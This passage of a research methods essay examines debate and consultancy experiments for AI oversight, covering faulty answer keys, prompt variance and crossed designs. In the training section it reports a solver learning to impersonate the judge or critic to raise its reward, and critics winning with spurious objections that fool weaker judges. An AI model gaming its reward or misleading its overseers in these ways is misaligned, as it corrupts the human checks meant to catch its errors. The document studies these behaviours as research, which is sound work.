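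Results within a single domain vary just as widely. On QuALITY, the effect of debate on human judges ranges from no difference to a 10-point advantage over consultancy. On Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, debate went from a clear benefit to no detectable benefit when only the models changed. Testing just one of those model pairings could therefore have suggested either that debate works for programming or that it doesn't.

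Both pairings tested on logic puzzles benefited from debate, but neither was tested on programs, and none of the programming pairs was tested on puzzles. The design therefore can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of using Gemini or Claude models.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study gives the best evidence on how the benefit of debate varies by task, because it used the same debater and judges, with similar prompts, on all the text tasks. But only the tasks with a hidden article included instructions to quote it and a tool for checking quotations, so the benefit could come from the hidden text, the checkable evidence, or the combination.

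The science questions come closer to a controlled test because the same questions appear in both groups, with and without the hidden text. But the text is an expert's explanation of the right answer, so it also gives the debaters knowledge they may not have had. If debate helps more with the text, the reason could be either that the judge lacks information or that the debaters know the answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

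A faulty answer key can make a helpful protocol look harmful. This may have happened on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks in which automated tests decide whether a program is correct. In an earlier experiment on this benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed program. They suspected that the tests were faulty and audited the benchmark.

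One task asks for as many dates as there are days in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, the natural answer is ten dates, but the test subtracts one end date from the other and requires nine. Two debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved. Both programs failed the tests, so the judge's reasonable verdict counted as an error. Another test requires three files with the same name in one folder, which no real file system allows.

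The audit flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, or 57%. The most common problem was an instruction with two or more reasonable readings. Some tests crashed or required something impossible, and others were so weak that a trivial program could pass. When a weak test passes a buggy program, a judge who spots the bug is marked wrong for rejecting the program.

Random mistakes in the key would only shrink the effect of debate. If a share e of the right-or-wrong labels is wrong, and debate helps equally on those items and the rest, then

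measured effect = (1 − 2e) × true effect

If 20% of the labels were wrong, a true 10-point benefit would appear as 6 points. It would appear negative only if more than half of the labels were wrong.

A reversal happens much more easily when debate helps most on the items where the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is right for 70 of 100 programs and wrong for 30. On the 70, the judge is right 85% of the time after debate and 75% after consultancy. On the other 30, a debater explains why the program does what the instructions ask, so the judge is right 90% of the time after debate but only 50% after consultancy. Scored against the faulty key, the judge's accuracy on those 30 appears to be 10% after debate and 50% after consultancy.

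measured accuracy after debate = 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 10% = 62.5%

measured accuracy after consultancy = 0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 50% = 67.5%

Debate appears to cost 5 points. With a correct key, the scores would be 86.5% and 67.5%, a benefit of 19 points.

The bias can also favour debate. A critic might correctly predict that a sound program will fail a broken test and persuade the judge to reject the program. The judge would then agree with the key for a bad reason, and the verdict would count as a success for debate. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger without inspecting individual tasks.

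Elasky and colleagues corrected the instructions or tests for 768 tasks, including some that the first pass had not flagged, and set aside 4 that they could not repair without changing the problem. They checked each proposed test against a known good solution. Their process also independently found nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. But they report no results from new debates on the corrected tasks, so their explanation for the 90% figure is plausible but untested.

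The corrections could introduce their own bias, because the reviewers, mostly language models, read debate transcripts to find faults. If a persuasive debater convinced a reviewer that a sound test was unfair, the revised key would favour the verdicts that debate tends to produce. Reviewers who had not seen the debates could check a sample of tasks for this bias.

Answer keys are a concern on other tasks too. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 TruthfulQA debates that their strongest judge had apparently got wrong, and found that 6 of the questions were ambiguous and the debater assigned the wrong answer had exploited a reading that supported it. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. No outside experts checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote. Some of the difference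 between these studies' results may therefore come from how reliably each team knew the right answers.

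## Designs that separate protocol, prompt and question effects

A crossed design separates the effects of task, model and prompt by combining every version of one factor with every version of the others. If researchers use each debater prompt in each domain, they can compare domains by averaging over prompts, and vice versa.

### Writing and tuning the prompts

Researchers first write down what each protocol requires. For debates about stories like Mara's, debaters might have to defend the assigned answer, support it with passages from the story and respond to the opponent's most damaging point. Consultants would follow the same rules on evidence but answer the judge's questions instead of responding to an opponent. Prompts that meet these requirements can vary in their phrasing, the order of their instructions and how they describe the model's role.

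Several people then each write a pair of prompts from the specification, one for debaters and one for consultants, so that an unusually clear writer helps both protocols. One of the pairs can come from an earlier experiment.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' writing, gives rules for writing alternative versions of a prompt. Researchers should settle the content first, vary only features that are irrelevant to the task, and have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting data. Versions that change the task exaggerate the effect of wording, while nearly identical versions hide it.

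One faulty prompt can greatly inflate the variance attributed to wording. Messing tried five prompts on MMLU exam questions. One prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of its answers were cut off. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%. In a debate experiment, a prompt that invites debaters to concede good points would also depart from the specified protocol, so researchers should test it as a separate one.

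Researchers then tune the prompts for each protocol toward a stated aim, such as a higher win rate, using the same number of drafts, the same practice questions and the same limit on model calls. The practice questions must not reappear in the test.

Two protocols can end up with different settings even when both had the same chance to benefit from tuning. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants, they tried a lower learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for both. The lower rate produced better debaters but did not raise the consultants' win rate, so they used it only for debate.

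Finally, the researchers settle the wording of every prompt, including the judge's, before anyone runs the test questions. If they later find a mistake in one pair, they correct it and rerun that pair on all its questions.

### Running the prompts across questions and domains

Suppose a team has five prompt pairs and 100 questions in each of three domains. In a split design, the team randomly assigns each question to one prompt pair, so that each pair gets 20 questions from each domain. This takes 300 debates and 600 consultancies, because each question needs one consultant for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. In a fully crossed design, every question runs with every pair, which takes five times as many sessions, or 4,500.

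In both designs, the team runs each question through both protocols with the same prompt pair and subtracts the consultancy score from the debate score. Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on questions completed in every format, so that no format was tested on easier questions.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes code for analysing crossed data with a mixed model, and warns that the basic version has only random intercepts. These let a well-written prompt pair raise accuracy by the same amount under both protocols. Random slopes also let the gap between the protocols differ from pair to pair. Without them, the analysis assumes that every pair produces the same protocol effect, which the experiment is supposed to check.

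### Adding prompts to the variance formula

The variance formula for domains and questions now needs a third term. With P prompt pairs,

variance of the average effect = σ_d² / D + σ_p² / P + σ_q² / (D × n)

where σ_p is the standard deviation of the true protocol effect from one prompt pair to another. Messing builds the variance in the same way, dividing each source of variation by the number of cases that the average covers.

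Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points between domains, 5 between prompt pairs and 60 between questions. With three domains of 100 questions and one prompt pair, the variance is

36/3 + 25/1 + 3,600/300 = 12 + 25 + 12 = 49

and the standard error is √49, or 7.0 points. The single prompt pair contributes half of the variance. Doubling the number of questions lowers the standard error only to 6.6 points, while splitting the original 300 questions among five prompt pairs lowers it to 5.4 without any extra debates.

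| Domains | Questions in each | Prompt pairs | Domain term | Prompt term | Question term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 12 | 25 | 12 | 7.0 points |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 12 | 25 | 6 | 6.6 points |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5.4 points |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 25 | 12 | 6.2 points |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 | 25 | 0.1 | 5.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 | 12 | 4.3 points |

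If all domains share one prompt pair, adding domains leaves the prompt term at 25, so the standard error cannot fall below 5 points. This limit applies to the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, whose nine tasks largely share their prompt wording. Writing a new pair for each domain would give a standard error of 5.7 points with three domains. But if debate then did better on stories than on puzzles, either the task or the prompt could be the cause.

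A team with one prompt pair couldn't calculate the 7.0 from its own data, because its results contain no variation between prompts. It could calculate only the other two terms, which give a standard error of √24, or 4.9 points.

The formula assumes that the domains and prompt pairs are like random draws from those the claim covers, that questions within a domain are independent, and that the standard deviations are known. If five prompt pairs have true effects with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among all such pairs runs from about 3 to 14 points, assuming the effects are normally distributed. With ten pairs, it runs from about 3 to 9 points. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for this reason.

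The formula also leaves out interactions between prompts and domains. Suppose some prompt pairs suit some domains better than others, with a standard deviation of 4 points. This adds 16 / (D × P) to the variance, which raises the standard error from 7.0 to 7.4 with one pair but only from 5.4 to 5.5 with five. Leaving out the interaction therefore understates the standard error most for the one-prompt design. Prompts can also interact with models, as when the same edit helped a Qwen judge and hurt a gpt-oss judge, so these figures apply to one set of models.

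Full crossing adds less precision than its cost suggests. The 60 points between questions combine lasting differences, such as a story that suits debate, with the luck of a single run. If lasting differences account for 1,600 of the 3,600 and luck for the other 2,000, full crossing reduces the question term to

1,600/300 + 2,000/1,500 = 6.7

and the standard error to 4.9 points, compared with 5.4 for the split design.

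Full crossing is much better for measuring how much the wording matters. In the split design, each prompt pair's average comes from only 60 questions and has a standard error of 7.7 points, which would hide a 5-point spread between pairs. When all five pairs share the same 300 questions, lasting differences between questions cancel in comparisons between pairs, and luck adds a standard error of only about 2.6 points to each average. A team should split its questions if it mainly wants the average effect and cross them if it wants to measure prompt sensitivity.

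### Reporting the result

Suppose the team ran the fully crossed design and, for simplicity, that luck played no part. It could publish the protocol effect, in points, for every combination:

| Prompt pair | Stories | Programs | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 20 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| E | 22 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 16 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

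The average benefit is 10 points, but a team that used only pair A would have reported 4, and a team that used only pair E would have reported 16. The average is 7 points after leaving out stories, 10 after leaving out programs and 13 after leaving out puzzles, so no single domain is responsible for the whole benefit.

Some readers may need to know how a protocol performs with its best prompt rather than its average across prompts. *State of What Art?* (2024), which called for testing language models on many paraphrases of an instruction, found that one family of models matched another on the best instructions but fell behind on average. Debate could likewise beat consultancy when both have their best prompts and lose when both have ordinary ones. A developer with time to tune prompts would care about the result with the best prompts, while someone writing a prompt once would care about the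 result with ordinary ones.

The width of the interval depends on how broad the claim is. If the 10-point average had come from the split design, a claim about only these five prompt pairs and three domains would have a standard error of 3.5 points, from the question term alone, and an interval from about 3 to 17. A claim about prompts and tasks of this kind in general would have a standard error of 5.4 points and an interval from about −1 to 21, even if the standard deviations were known exactly. A team can publish both intervals, as Awuni and colleagues did for their three wordings.

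Researchers also need to treat models as a sample if their claim extends beyond the models tested. In an example with simulated data, Kishore calculates the reliability of a panel of three models on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.93 if the panel represents capable models in general and 0.98 if the claim is only about those three.

Readers also need the prompts. Carro and colleagues published their debater template, with placeholders for details such as the debaters' names and the word limit. A full record would also include the consultant and judge prompts, the specification, the number of drafts for each protocol, the practice questions and the exact model versions. Other researchers could then add a sixth prompt pair to the same table without repeating the first five.

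### What a shared benchmark fixes and leaves open

A common software framework would make crossed experiments easier to run, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built one for their 2025 benchmark. Their Python package, SOlib, lets researchers run any protocol with any debater model, judge and set of labelled questions. It also standardises the score, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The version they report equals twice the difference between the judge's belief in a truthful AI and its belief in a lying one, so the maximum is 2.

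They demonstrated the benchmark on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge:

| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The four versions of debate differ in the number of turns and in whether the debaters write at the same time. Neither feature had a significant effect. The researchers did not vary the wording of the prompts.

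The most striking result is how badly consultancy scored. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest this happened because the judge could question the AI, which made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultancy and single-argument prompts also differ. The single-argument AI gets the debater's prompt, which refers to an opponent that doesn't exist in that protocol and suggests looking for a plausible reading of the question that would make the assigned answer right. The consultant is instead told that it doesn't matter whether the arguments are correct and that convincing the judge is the "sole goal". That wording might encourage more misleading arguments. Running both protocols with both styles of prompt would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the questioning.

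The benchmark standardises how researchers run and score a protocol, but leaves them to choose the prompts, domains and judges. A single official prompt pair would have the same drawback as inherited prompts, but a set of five or ten pairs, with questions from several domains, would avoid much of it.

### Training debaters instead of relying on prompts

Training offers another way to reduce the influence of wording, because rewards can override a debater's original instructions.

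In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues showed for the first time that training language models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on transcripts of earlier debates and then on debates against itself. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. On 433 questions about stories, self-play raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while similar training for consultants produced no clear change.

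By the end of self-play, the debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants mostly repeated quotations they had already used. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, it ranked debaters from different stages of training in almost the same order as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The debaters had apparently learned ways of arguing that work on more than one judge.

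The published p-value for the 4-point gain, below one in a million, overstates the evidence that 433 questions can provide. A 4-point gain is about 17 questions. If each question counted once, the p-value would be about 0.00002 even if all 17 changes were in the same direction and none went the other way. The test must have used repeated debates, several stages of training or the judge's confidence, none of which adds new questions. The experiment also covered only one domain and used prompts based on those of Khan and colleagues.

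Two teams published experiments in 2026 that trained models on mathematics, with one model proposing a solution and a critic attacking it. Kenton and colleagues ran one and describe the other, by Wells and colleagues (2026), as having mixed results. In the latter, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections that fooled the weaker judge. Its comparison with consultancy is tentative because Wells and colleagues put more work into their debate prompts than into their consultancy prompts, and their main results came from a single random seed.

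In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate made the judge harder to fool. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or the absent critic, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

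The small difference in peak accuracy is weaker evidence than the contrast in how training went. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one question as independent. They compared three baseline runs with four pooled debate runs, three with different word limits for the critic and one with a different critic prompt. Pooling averages over a little variation in wording, but one run with a different prompt is not enough to tell how much wording matters. They also used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep training stable, so the protocols differed in training settings too.

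Kenton and colleagues think the two 2026 experiments got different results partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their starting model could nearly always solve. But the models, judges and training methods also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Which choices survive training

Training tends to remove the effects of an instruction if following it lowers the model's reward. The solvers that Kenton and colleagues instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction after about 20% of the training steps. The critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge never learned to ignore its instruction, because the judge kept accepting the errors it invented. Training will therefore probably remove the effects of a debater prompt that encourages bluffing only if the judge detects the bluffs.

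The judge's instructions are different because they help decide which arguments earn a reward. In the debate version of their judge prompt, Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. This was untrue of the default critic, which was instructed to confirm correct solutions. The warning might have made the judge more sceptical of criticism, an effect that could not occur in the baseline because it had no critic. Training can't remove a difference like this, and may magnify it as the debaters learn what the judge rewards.

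The same applies to rules that the reward enforces. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by setting a limit in the prompt and deducting reward for exceeding it. If the limit had only been in the prompt, the critic might have learned to exceed it, since longer objections won.

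The choice of training questions also matters. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the reward rose faster on those problems, but the gains carried over less well to new ones. Their test problems came from the same collection as their training problems, so the results don't show whether a critic that had learned to find errors in algebra would help with a story.

For trained debaters, the term for debater prompts may shrink, but the domain term stays, and the variance formula needs new terms for judge prompts and training runs. If the protocol effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across training runs, using a single run adds 25 to the variance, the same amount as using a single prompt pair did. Separating these effects would take several training runs per protocol, more than one judge prompt, and questions from several domains.

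### When one prompt is enough

Adding prompt pairs can require little extra computation. Repeating the full 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues with each of five prompt pairs would have raised the total from about 5 million model calls to about 25 million, but splitting the questions among the pairs would have kept it near 5 million. A split design mainly adds the time people spend writing and tuning the prompts.

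Adding prompts is not always the best use of a budget. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats would have cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing therefore recommends running a small crossed pilot to find the sources of variation before paying for a large experiment.

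A team that is still finding out whether its experiment works can reasonably run an even smaller pilot with one prompt pair. The pilot can show whether debaters concede, whether a program can read the judge's verdicts, and how often the two protocols give different results on the same question. One prompt pair, like one domain, is also enough to show that debate can help or to refute a claim that it always does. A company with one fixed set of prompts may never need to test another.

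What a one-prompt pilot can claim is limited to its own wording and kinds of question: "With these prompts, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories." It can also include an estimate of how much prompts would have to vary to undermine a broader claim about such questions. Khan and colleagues found a 22-point advantage for debate on 400 questions. With a standard deviation of 60 points between questions, the standard error from questions alone is 3 points. For the 95% interval to include zero, the total standard error would have to be at least 22/1.96, or 11.2 points, so the standard deviation between prompt pairs would have to be at least

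√(11.2² − 3²) = 10.8 points

For an 8-point advantage, 2.8 points would be enough. The calculation assumes that the one prompt pair was drawn at random from those a competent team might write. If the team put more work into tuning its debate prompt than its consultancy prompt, that would add bias on top of this variation.
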